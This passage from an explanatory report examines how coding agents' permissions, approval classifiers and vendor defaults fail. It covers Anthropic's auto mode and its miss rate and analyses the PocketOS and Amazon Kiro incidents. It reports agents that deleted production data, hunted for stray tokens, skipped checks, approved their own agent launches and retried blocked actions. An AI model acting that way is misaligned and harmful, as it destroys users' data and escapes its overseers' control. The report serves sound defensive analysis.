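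Habits have improved slowly since then. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compared the same 18,938 workflows in December 2022 and September 2024. The share with no permissions line, which therefore relied on the default, fell only from 84.7% to 74.9%, although GitHub had been promoting better practice throughout. These workflows came from active, popular projects, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 2022 study's. Organisations that leave an agent's default permissions unchanged are repeating a habit they already had with simpler automation.

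### OpenAI and Garner Health

OpenAI makes Codex, so it knows the settings unusually well. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it configures Codex internally. It tightened some of the product's defaults and loosened others:

| Setting | Codex default, June 2026 | OpenAI's own staff, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent can write without asking | The active workspace | Known development folders as well |
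| Network access for commands | Off unless the user approves | Open for listed addresses, blocked for some, approval for unfamiliar ones |
| Who answers approval requests | The user | An automatic reviewer handles some of them |
| Full access without a sandbox | Available to the user | Unavailable |

Administrators set the most important limits as requirements, but OpenAI can still test different settings for particular teams. OpenAI stores login credentials in the operating system's protected keyring rather than in ordinary configuration files, and requires staff to sign in through its own workspace.

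Codex also follows rules for individual commands. These let engineers' agents view pull requests or inspect Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers, without approval and outside the sandbox. The rules restrict commands but do not necessarily restrict the data those commands can retrieve. The published Kubernetes rule allows any command that begins with "kubectl get", which can also retrieve stored passwords if the engineer's account permits it. OpenAI does not describe how tightly it restricts the accounts used for these commands, so what an agent can access may still depend on what each engineer can access.

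OpenAI records Codex prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. When security software flags something unusual, another AI agent reads these records and helps the security team judge whether Codex made a harmless mistake or did something serious. OpenAI also uses the records to see how often the sandbox interrupts people and which settings need adjusting, so it can narrow access without guessing what staff need. However, it publishes no figures on blocks, mistakes or incidents, and most companies would struggle to spare the staff time this takes.

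Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, relies more on the model developer's judgement. In February 2026 it gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its core systems, including sales records, customer support and company data. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that platform engineering manager Evan Magnussen and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session. Staff previously maintained lists of approved commands by hand.

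Magnussen's one change to auto mode was to stop it from approving messages to other people. Teams that work on the company's most valuable intellectual property also adjusted how permissive the classifier was. Garner has standard workflows and records what its agents do. But Anthropic's classifier decides most of what runs without a person's approval, and many of the company's users are not programmers and may be less able to judge a command themselves.

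Vorwerck's article is Anthropic marketing material and is unlikely to include companies with bad experiences, but it shows that customers add different controls to the same default. Gusto, a payroll and personnel software company, sends MCP traffic through a proxy that restricts tools, so its agents have narrow permissions before auto mode reviews anything. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had started to build a system in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, but he dropped it when auto mode arrived. Nuro's engineers still block the most dangerous commands with deny rules, but the company no longer has a reviewer whose policy it wrote.

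### Can permissions follow each task?

The organisations described so far set permissions for a person, a team or a product. Least privilege would require a new set of permissions for every task, which is impractical if an administrator has to choose each set. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a small model could choose the permissions from the task's description.

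The test used 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 that covered actions such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained the model on 500 requests, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested it on the other 100. The model estimated how likely a request was to need each permission, and the system required more confidence before granting a riskier one. The system then removed any permission that the department's role did not allow.

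To measure the result, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. All 15 together weigh 31, so the reduction in exposure for a task is:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{weight of the permissions granted}}{31}$$

| Method | Average weight granted | Reduction | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permission | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role limits | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
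| Role limits and the model | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The reduction cannot reach 100% without stopping the agent from working. Of the 4.85 points that remained, only about half a point was unnecessary, so even perfect permissions would have achieved at most about an 86% reduction. Role limits, which most companies use to manage employees' access, left agents with more than four times as much weighted access.

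However, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, and would either fail or prompt a request for more access. With only 100 test tasks, the 95% interval for this rate is about 16% to 32%. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary, averaged across permission types. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission in the main comparison, but gave 42% of tasks at least one unnecessary permission.

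Missing permissions may also create a security problem. Anthropic found that agents that lack access sometimes try to get around restrictions. Noyan's experiment predicted permissions but never ran an agent, so it could not show how an agent would respond to a refusal. An organisation could begin in observe-only mode, which records what the system would have refused but does not block it, and use the results to correct the model before enforcing its decisions.

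Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The rules had no effect when the model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the model, they blocked 31% of the data team's legitimate tasks. The team's role included both an uploaded-file permission and a web permission, so the rule removed web access even from tasks that would never open an uploaded file. A rule applied only when the agent tried to use both permissions would avoid most of these errors, but Noyan did not test one.

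The results come from one author and a synthetic company, and every test request was legitimate. An attacker who can alter the task description may be able to make the model grant too many permissions. The system also chooses permissions before work begins, but real agents often need different ones partway through.

A better model would not fix every error. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for permission to read the database, which covered both harmless and confidential tables. Noyan recommends splitting this permission by how sensitive the data is. A company can do this for its own database, but for an outside service it has to wait for the platform to offer a narrower permission.

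## Does evidence about a model's behaviour reach the people who configure its access?

Evidence about overreach has the most influence inside the company that collected it. Anthropic used records of its own agents' mistakes to build and test auto mode, so the evidence shaped a default that its customers now receive. Anyone outside the company can read the system cards, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do not mention them in their recent guides for administrators.

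### From an incident log to a product default

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic describes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. It attributes all of these incidents to overreach and refers readers to the sections of the Opus 4.6 system card that document the same pattern. The designers of auto mode considered four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overreach, an honest mistake about what an action would affect, instructions planted by an attacker, and a model with goals of its own. They tuned the classifier to the first two because they had real examples of both from internal testing.

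Several incidents in the log closely match default rules. After a login error, one agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode's rules prohibit scanning credential stores for usable tokens. Another agent failed a pre-deployment check and retried with an option that skipped it. The rules also prohibit skipping safeguards on shared infrastructure.

Some later rules cover behaviour like that in the Mythos Preview incident, in which the model simulated a keypress to approve the launch of another agent. By November 2026, the classifier blocked both launching an unsupervised agent and sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window, which Anthropic treats as an agent changing its own permissions. Anthropic does not say that these rules came from the incident, but the incident gave it good reason to write them.

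The 52 cases behind the classifier's 17% miss rate also came from real sessions. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage and test changes to the instructions. A classifier usually does somewhat worse on new cases than on those used to develop it, so the true miss rate may be higher.

Evidence from outside can follow the same route. After Apollo Research shared its successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

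Anthropic's staff also use auto mode by default, so the company keeps collecting evidence about it. In one case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic learns less about mistakes that happen when customers use auto mode. Customers notice when the classifier blocks a harmless action, because their work stops, and they can report it. But they may never notice an overreaching action that the classifier allowed.

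Customers receive the result as a set of rules. They can print the full list with one command, and when the classifier blocks an action, it usually names the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". So an administrator can learn which kinds of action worried Anthropic, but not how often each model attempts them.

Evidence of overreach can also stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Withholding a model protects every potential customer, including those who never read a system card. But developers can only release a model or withhold it, and they do release models that sometimes overreach. Administrators then have to decide which permissions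 to deny those models.

### Other companies' harnesses and tool platforms

A company that builds its own harness can read a model's system card, but the rates in it were measured in other harnesses. Trajectory Labs, for example, compared Claude Code and Codex using the same browser tools for both, without the safeguards in the browser extensions that Anthropic and OpenAI provide. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measurement of the models, not of everything that protects a user. Another harness maker could use such results to choose between models, but would still have to test the chosen model with its own controls.

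Auto-review, a feature of the code editor Cursor, also relies on a classifier. In *Auto-review stays greyed out even with BYOK off*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user could not turn the feature on. The reply explained that Auto-review needs a classifier model hosted by Cursor, and that only a couple of models can do the job. Access therefore depended on which model was available to check actions. The thread gives no sign that Cursor considered how often the acting model overreaches, though one support thread is little evidence of how the company designed the feature.

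Companies that embed Claude Code in their own platforms can also decide which model runs. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the platform's choice takes precedence over the model in an administrator's managed settings. The administrator's list of permitted models still applies unless the platform supplies its own list. The platform could therefore run a different model from the one an administrator chose because of its system card.

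Many agent makers publish little evidence about how their agents behave. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents and found no internal safety results for 25. Makers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. A system card for the underlying model doesn't fill this gap, because it describes tests in other harnesses.

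Tool platforms have even less opportunity to use evidence about a model's behaviour. A GitHub token has an owner and a set of scopes, neither of which identifies the model using it. GitHub could not give a less reliable model narrower scopes unless it knew which model was using the token.

Cloud platforms that resell models know which one is running. AWS's document *Claude Opus 4.8* gives customers the launch date (28 May 2026), a promise not to retire the model for at least a year, and limits of one million tokens of input and 128,000 of output. These details help customers plan for capacity and replacement, but not decide what an agent should be allowed to do.

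There is a reasonable argument that tool platforms should ignore evidence about how a model tends to behave. Microsoft warns against relying on prompts or on assurances that an agent "will only do X" instead of firm limits on its access. A limit that works only for well-behaved models isn't firm, so a platform should design its scopes for the worst-behaved model likely to use them. The evidence could still help a platform decide what to build first. For example, Anthropic recorded searches for stray credentials, which are a reason to replace long-lived tokens with short-lived ones.

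### What administrators' guides contain

Administrators are the people most likely to need advice on a model's behaviour, since they can change its access. The guides they follow explain how to apply limits in considerable detail:

| Guide | Measured behaviour of a model | System card | Permission advice that differs by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's setup guide, May 2026 | None | Not mentioned | None |
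| OpenAI's guide to managed configuration, June 2026 | None | Not mentioned | None |
| Microsoft's least-privilege guide, July 2026 | None | Not mentioned | None |

Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* guides administrators through choosing a provider, delivering settings, deciding which limits to enforce, monitoring use and handling data. It gives practical warnings, for example that blocking Claude's web tool achieves little if the agent can still download a page with a shell command. The December version adds more ways to restrict models and linked GitHub accounts, but it still does not mention any system card or measured behaviour.

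OpenAI's guide describes how administrators can apply different requirements to different groups of users, and different sandboxes to different machines, such as a stricter one for laptops than for remote development computers. The guide describes no way to vary either by model, so an administrator who trusted one model less would have to restrict everyone in a group or on a machine, whichever model they used.

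Some of the advice would reduce overreach anyway. OpenAI's example configuration prevents Codex from reading .env files and SSH keys, which leaves fewer stray credentials for an agent to find. On Windows, however, the restriction covers only Codex's own file tools, so a program started from the shell can still read the files. OpenAI presents the setting as a general precaution. An administrator who knew that blocked agents tend to search for credentials would have a stronger reason to use it.

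Administrators can reach Anthropic's evidence through links. The page on permission modes links to the engineering article about auto mode, which reports the 17% miss rate and cites the relevant sections of the Opus 4.6 system card. Someone who only wants to choose a starting mode has little reason to follow those links, and the system card describes a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

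Anthropic does give advice about the behaviour of particular models, but it concerns assigning work rather than configuring access. It says its Fable models investigate before they act and check their own work more often than smaller models do. It recommends giving them larger tasks, describing the outcome rather than the steps, and omitting reminders to test. It also suggests using them for ambiguous problems, including debugging during outages. Outages are among the conditions in which Anthropic's own agents most often tried to get around restrictions, so this suggestion would be more useful with advice about the agent's credentials.

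Putting overreach rates into setup guides would solve only part of the problem, because new models appear every few weeks and an administrator could easily misread a rate from another company's tasks. A short note on the conditions under which a model overreaches would stay accurate for longer and help administrators identify specific changes.

### Why auto mode depends on the model

In one case, Anthropic does make a permission setting depend on the model. When Anthropic first offered auto mode on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could use it. The list has grown since:

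| Date in 2026 | Models that could use auto mode on these platforms | Starting mode if nobody had chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Opus 4.7 and 4.8, after the customer opted in | Manual |
| September | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 or later, Fable models | Manual |
| November | Sonnet 5 or later, Opus 4.7 or later, Haiku 5.5, Fable models | Auto for these models, Manual for others |

*Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* (emi, 2026) describes a simple experiment that confirmed the restriction works as documented. When emi started Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, auto mode was not among the available modes. It appeared after emi switched to Opus 4.8 with a single command.

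Anthropic's June announcement does not explain its list of models, and Anthropic has not said that it trusted the newer ones more. The closest thing to an explanation is in Anthropic's *Availability by model provider*, which groups auto mode with features that depend on "a server-side capability that not every provider exposes". This explains why platforms differ, but not why Opus 4.7 qualified on Bedrock and Opus 4.6 did not.

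In September, Anthropic supported auto mode with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on its own API but not on Amazon Bedrock. The models' tendency to overreach is a poor explanation for this difference, because a model should be no more likely to overreach when a customer buys it through Amazon.

A technical explanation better fits the stricter list on the cloud platforms, although Anthropic has not confirmed it. By November, the classifier normally ran on Sonnet 5, but Claude Code generally used the session's own model as the classifier if a provider did not offer Sonnet 5 or an organisation had excluded it. On a platform where this might happen, the session's model has to be good enough to judge actions as well as perform them.

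The minimum on Anthropic's own API is harder to interpret. It excluded Opus 4.5 and included Opus 4.6, which did much better in Anthropic's tests of destructive actions. Anthropic may have chosen this minimum because of those tests. But Opus 4.6 was also its newest Opus model when auto mode appeared in March, and companies often support new features only on current models.

### What happens when the model is upgraded

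A permission usually stays in place when the model that uses it changes. Claude Code's settings file, for example, can allow a certain command and separately set the model to "opus", an alias for whichever Opus version Anthropic currently recommends on the customer's platform. When the alias moves to a new version, the rule allowing the command remains and the agent keeps its credentials, even if nobody has considered whether the new model should have them.

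On the cloud platforms, an upgrade can also change the approval policy. In November 2026, the aliases and the rules for auto mode combined as follows, for interactive sessions on a recent version of Claude Code where nobody had chosen a permission mode:

| Platform | "opus" | "sonnet" | "haiku" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Opus 5.5, starts in auto mode | Sonnet 4.5, starts in Manual | Haiku 4.5, starts in Manual |
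| Microsoft Foundry | Opus 4.6, starts in Manual | Sonnet 4.5, starts in Manual | Haiku 4.5, starts in Manual |

The same word in a settings file therefore produced auto mode on Bedrock and manual approval on Foundry. Under the two documented rules, if Anthropic moved Bedrock's "sonnet" alias to Sonnet 5, sessions that used the alias would start in auto mode even if no one in the organisation had edited a permission. An administrator who managed models and permissions on separate pages could easily miss the change.

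Classmethod reported that version 2.1.207, released in July, made Opus 4.8 the default model on Bedrock and Google's platform and removed the need to opt in to auto mode there. Users who had kept all the default settings got a new model and, because that model qualified for auto mode, the option to use it. Their sessions still started in Manual at that time.

Even a setting that names a specific version may not stay fixed. When users who connected directly to Anthropic's API had saved Fable 5 as their model, a later version of Claude Code replaced it with the alias "fable", which pointed to Fable 5.1, and displayed a notice once. The update did not change models that administrators had set in managed settings. However, an entry for "claude-fable-5" in their lists of permitted models also permits Fable 5.1, so an administrator who approved Fable 5 after reading its system card has also approved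 the later model.

Administrators can prevent most of these surprises. They can specify an exact model version, or use an automatic check that can block a user's request to switch models. *Claude Code v2.1.173 to v2.1.175 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a setting from June that applies the administrator's list to the default model too. Anthropic introduced another setting the same month that blocks versions of Claude Code above a chosen maximum, so an organisation can test a release before its staff receive it.

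These controls give an administrator time to review a new model but no instructions for the review. Microsoft recommends that organisations require fresh approval when an agent's workflow changes materially, but does not mention a change of model. An organisation could reasonably treat a new model as a material change, since Anthropic's September audit showed that a newer model can improve on one kind of overreach and get worse on another.

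### What EU law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to share information with their customers but does not clearly require them to share overreach rates. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and include at least the items listed in Annex XII.

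Annex XII requires information on the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and how it interacts with other software. It also covers the technical requirements for integration and information about the training data. It does not list test results. A harness maker could argue that a known tendency to exceed authority is a "limitation" and that Annex XII is only a minimum. A developer could reply that legislators would have mentioned behavioural tests if they had meant to require them.

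Regulators are entitled to more of this evidence than customers are. For models that pose systemic risk, the Act's Annex XI requires developers to document their evaluation methods and results, and the EU's AI Office can request them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign voluntarily, addresses model behaviour more directly. Its safety and security chapter includes a model's propensities among the sources of risk that signatories must consider, and they report their assessments to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code's standard form for informing other companies covers much the same information as Annex XII and does not include propensity results.

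Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to supply instructions to the organisations that use them. The instructions must state how accurate and robust the system is, describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and explain how people can oversee it. If an agent in a recruitment system were known to bypass approval, this would probably belong in the instructions. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the article, however much access it had.

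These duties also do not apply yet. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Even then, the duty to inform the user's organisation will fall on the company that provides the complete system. That company may depend on the model's developer for evidence that Annex XII does not require the developer to provide.

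### Who could calculate the risk?

Suppose that a company's agents take 100,000 consequential actions a month, and that one in 10,000 exceeds what the user authorised. The company uses an approval check that misses 17% of overreaching actions. If *n* is the number of actions, *r* the overreach rate and *g* the share that the check misses, the expected number of uncaught actions *U* is:

$$U = n \times r \times g = 100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.17 = 1.7$$

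If the events are independent, the company has about an 82% chance of at least one uncaught action in a month, and should expect around 20 in a year. The overreach rate is hypothetical, and no single party knows all the values the calculation needs:

| Value | In the example | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 100,000 a month | The deploying organisation, from its records |
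| Overreach rate | 1 in 10,000 | Nobody in advance; the model developer has rates for its own tests and staff |
| Share missed by the check | 17% | The maker of the harness, from a small sample |
| Damage from each uncaught action | Not specified | The deploying organisation, with help from the tool platform |

The overreach rate is the most uncertain figure. If it were ten times higher in this company's environment, the company should expect 17 uncaught actions a month. Sampling error in the miss rate matters less, since a range of 9% to 30% gives between 0.9 and 3 uncaught actions a month. But Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate in March with Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, and users can choose another model, so a company's miss rate may differ from the published one.

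An agent that rewords a blocked action and tries again is more likely to get it through. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Claude Code reduces this risk by telling the agent not to work around a block and by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row.

The company could try to estimate its own overreach rate from the actions the check blocks, but most of them would be harmless. At Anthropic's March rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly block about 400 harmless actions a month and correctly block about eight overreaching ones. Only 2% of the blocked actions would be overreach, so someone would have to review them before the company could learn much about the model.

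Mistaken blocks could also account for a figure Anthropic reports from Gusto, the payroll software company. About 10% of Gusto's sessions contained a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions would have about a 10% chance of containing a block even if the agent never overreached. The classifier has changed since March and its error rate may now be lower, but a count of blocks doesn't show how many were justified.

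The damage depends on decisions that the model developer does not see. If the agents can only change branches that the code host can restore, 1.7 uncaught actions a month may result in a few hours of lost work. If they hold a credential that can erase customer records, a single uncaught action could be disastrous. The deploying organisation knows which credentials it has granted, and the tool platform knows whether it can reverse a deletion. An administrator needs both facts, along with the developer's evidence about the model, to decide whether the access is worth the risk.

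## When permissions failed, which party could have prevented it?

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Four months earlier, according to the Financial Times, an agent at Amazon had deleted part of a working system. More than one control could have prevented each failure, and the parties disagree about which control was at fault.

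### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS used Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the software for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at the hosting company Railway, using a Railway token it had searched for and found in a file unrelated to the job. A single request, which took nine seconds, deleted the production database that customers were using and the backups stored with it.

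Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's on the main points. The agent used a token stored on the user's machine, the token gave access to everything in the account, and nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's API carried out the request at once, as it would have for an ordinary script. Crane was publicly attacking Railway at the time, so the points they agree on are fairly reliable.

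The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The explanation is consistent with the request the agent sent, but it does not record why the agent sent it.

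The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a version-control program, so the rule as quoted didn't strictly cover the agent's deletion of a Railway volume, although its purpose was clear.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April, though published accounts disagree about the date. In the account he published on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, and that 23 April was the day before. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, describes Sunday 26 April as the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. It also quotes a Monday post in which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, referred to the incident "we saw yesterday". The later dates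 probably reflect when people heard about the deletion.

### How the data came back

Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the missing data over the weekend. Leib reports that Crane announced this on Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his post dated Monday 27 April, a difference that time zones could explain. Cooper said that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, which does not include the wait of about two days beforehand. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't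 be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Some records still describe the situation before the recovery. For example, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss". PocketOS and its customers lost the use of their data for a weekend, but Abdelwahab says the company got all of it back.

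### The founder's charges and his critics

Crane accused Cursor of advertising protections that did not work. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from altering or destroying production systems. He also cited a December 2025 case in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Cursor's rules and the safety rules PocketOS had added to the project were both text instructions to the model, and neither could block a request.

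Crane does not say whether he had allowed Cursor to run shell commands without asking. If somebody approved the deletion when Cursor asked, or PocketOS had turned the prompts off, the approval failure was largely PocketOS's own. If Cursor's default let the command run without a prompt, the failure was Cursor's. One reader of Tom's Hardware assumed that the agent was set to approve everything automatically, as many programmers' agents are, but there is no evidence that Crane's was.

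Cursor and Anthropic could have cleared up some of this, but coverage in the following days included no comment from either. ABC News had asked both companies for comment, Live Science was waiting for a reply from Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either. ABC's article also wrongly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", which makes two companies' decisions look like one company's.

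Crane made four main charges against Railway: its API deleted production data without confirmation, its tokens had unlimited permissions, its backups were stored in the same volume as the data, and it was promoting an MCP server, built on the same permission system, for agents to use. Railway largely concedes the first. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used did not.

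Crane's charge that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource is partly right. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit one to a workspace, a project or a single environment such as staging. His conclusion that "the right scope existed" is generous to Railway. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, which would normally involve production, so a token limited to staging would have been safe but probably useless. A token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume, because Railway did not let customers choose which operations a token allowed.

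Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens made the choice unclear, and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. One reason is that leaving the workspace field blank creates a token for the whole account, as the user jjao explains on Railway's forum in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*. An empty field therefore gives the widest access, the reverse of a fail-safe default. Neither side has said whether Crane's token was created this way.

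Each side is right about the backups, but they are describing different copies. Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the agent's request did remove those from view. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, and it says it does this whether or not a customer sets up backups. Crane evidently did not know that his data could be recovered from them.

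His critics replied that he had blamed everyone except PocketOS. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), he answers that the company had owned up to its mistake, which was "having a production key on our computer". He compares the vendors' safeguards to airbags that a driver has paid for but the car turns out not to have. The comparison fits the token better than the backups, because Railway had not made clear what the token could do, whereas its documentation did include the warning about backups. A company whose customers cannot operate without its data also has good reason to keep a recent copy elsewhere.

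Crane created the token for another purpose, and it became an ambient credential when he left it where the agent could read it. Nobody granted it to the agent, although Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions. The token widened *C* in the intersection of controls described earlier, and neither the sandbox nor the approval rules compensated for it. An expert quoted by IT Security Guru (2026) likewise called the incident an access control failure.

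### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. If an agent made the same request today, PocketOS would have an outage until somebody noticed and reversed the deletion.

In the article's title, Abdelwahab presents guardrails as the fix for the problem, and Railway has a feature called Guardrails. Railway (2026) announced it on 3 April, three weeks before the deletion. Its two policies at the time of the article let administrators stop other members from creating public web addresses and opening public network connections. Neither policy concerned deletion or applied to administrators, so the feature would not have stopped the agent.

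Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which improves on storing a token in a file. Users sign in through the browser, choose which workspaces and projects to share, and get short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk. He says the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but this is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway. The PocketOS agent called the API directly with a token it had found.

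Railway has been slower to change the tokens themselves. In an August 2026 copy of its instructions, Railway tells users to choose the narrowest token that does the job. But its *Public API* page recommends the account token, the broadest kind, for personal scripts and local development. Coding agents often run on the computers used for this work, so following the advice puts the broadest token where an agent is most likely to find it.

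The company has also introduced access groups, which determine which projects a person can reach through the dashboard, the API or the MCP server. They offer little protection to a founder who uses an administrator's account, because Railway gives workspace administrators access to every project.

In an August forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer asked for a read-only token to protect production from an agent. Railway had none, according to the accepted answer, which suggested using the MCP server with written instructions telling the agent to ask before changing production. PocketOS had relied on similar instructions in April.

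Many old Railway tokens stopped working in October for an unrelated reason. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that an intruder may have read the passwords and keys customers stored with Railway, and that the company invalidated API and project tokens created before the incident. Datta works for Prisma, a database company, and acknowledges that credentials for Prisma's own hosted databases can't be made read-only either.

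A delay on deleting volumes also does not help when an agent erases records without deleting the database that holds them. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

### Amazon and Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let Kiro change a system that customers used. The agent decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

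In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. In its published statements, it does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

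The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false, while The Decoder reports that Amazon said the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be accurate if the problem stayed inside the company, but too little is public to say who could have prevented it.

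The two descriptions of the December event are compatible because they concern different steps. Let *a* be the chance that an agent attempts a destructive action during a task, *b* the chance that its permissions let the action through, and *c* the chance that nobody can reverse it before it does harm. The chance of harm *H* is then:

$$H = a \times b \times c$$

The Financial Times described a failure in *a*, because the agent chose to delete something it should have repaired. Amazon attributed the outage to *b*, because the engineer's role had, in its words, "broader permissions than expected". The outage would not have happened if either factor had been zero, so each side can truthfully blame the factor it named. The PocketOS dispute has the same form, with Railway's missing delay as *c*.

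Amazon added that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. This is true of *b*, because a role that can delete an environment can do so for anyone who uses it. But the risk also depends on how often the user makes mistakes. To use invented rates, if an engineer with that role would wrongly delete the environment in one task out of 10,000, and an agent in one out of 1,000, the same misconfiguration would be ten times as dangerous with the agent. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison.

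According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon also said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. Somebody must therefore have either approved the deletion or configured Kiro not to ask, but Amazon has not said which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention, which makes it more likely that Kiro had been configured not to ask.

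The more important gap was one level up, in how AWS set permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally require it. An engineer could therefore remove the only human check. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access, which added a ceiling, in the sense used earlier, to a default that a single user could change. It also trained its staff.

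Amazon made the agent, ran the cloud platform and employed the engineer, so "user error" is also an odd label. Calling the failure user error blames Amazon as the deploying organisation but clears it as the maker of Kiro, which it sells to other companies. The new safeguards support blaming Amazon as the deployer, but they don't settle whether Kiro should have required approval before deleting a working environment, however its user had configured it.

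### Tests that reached real companies

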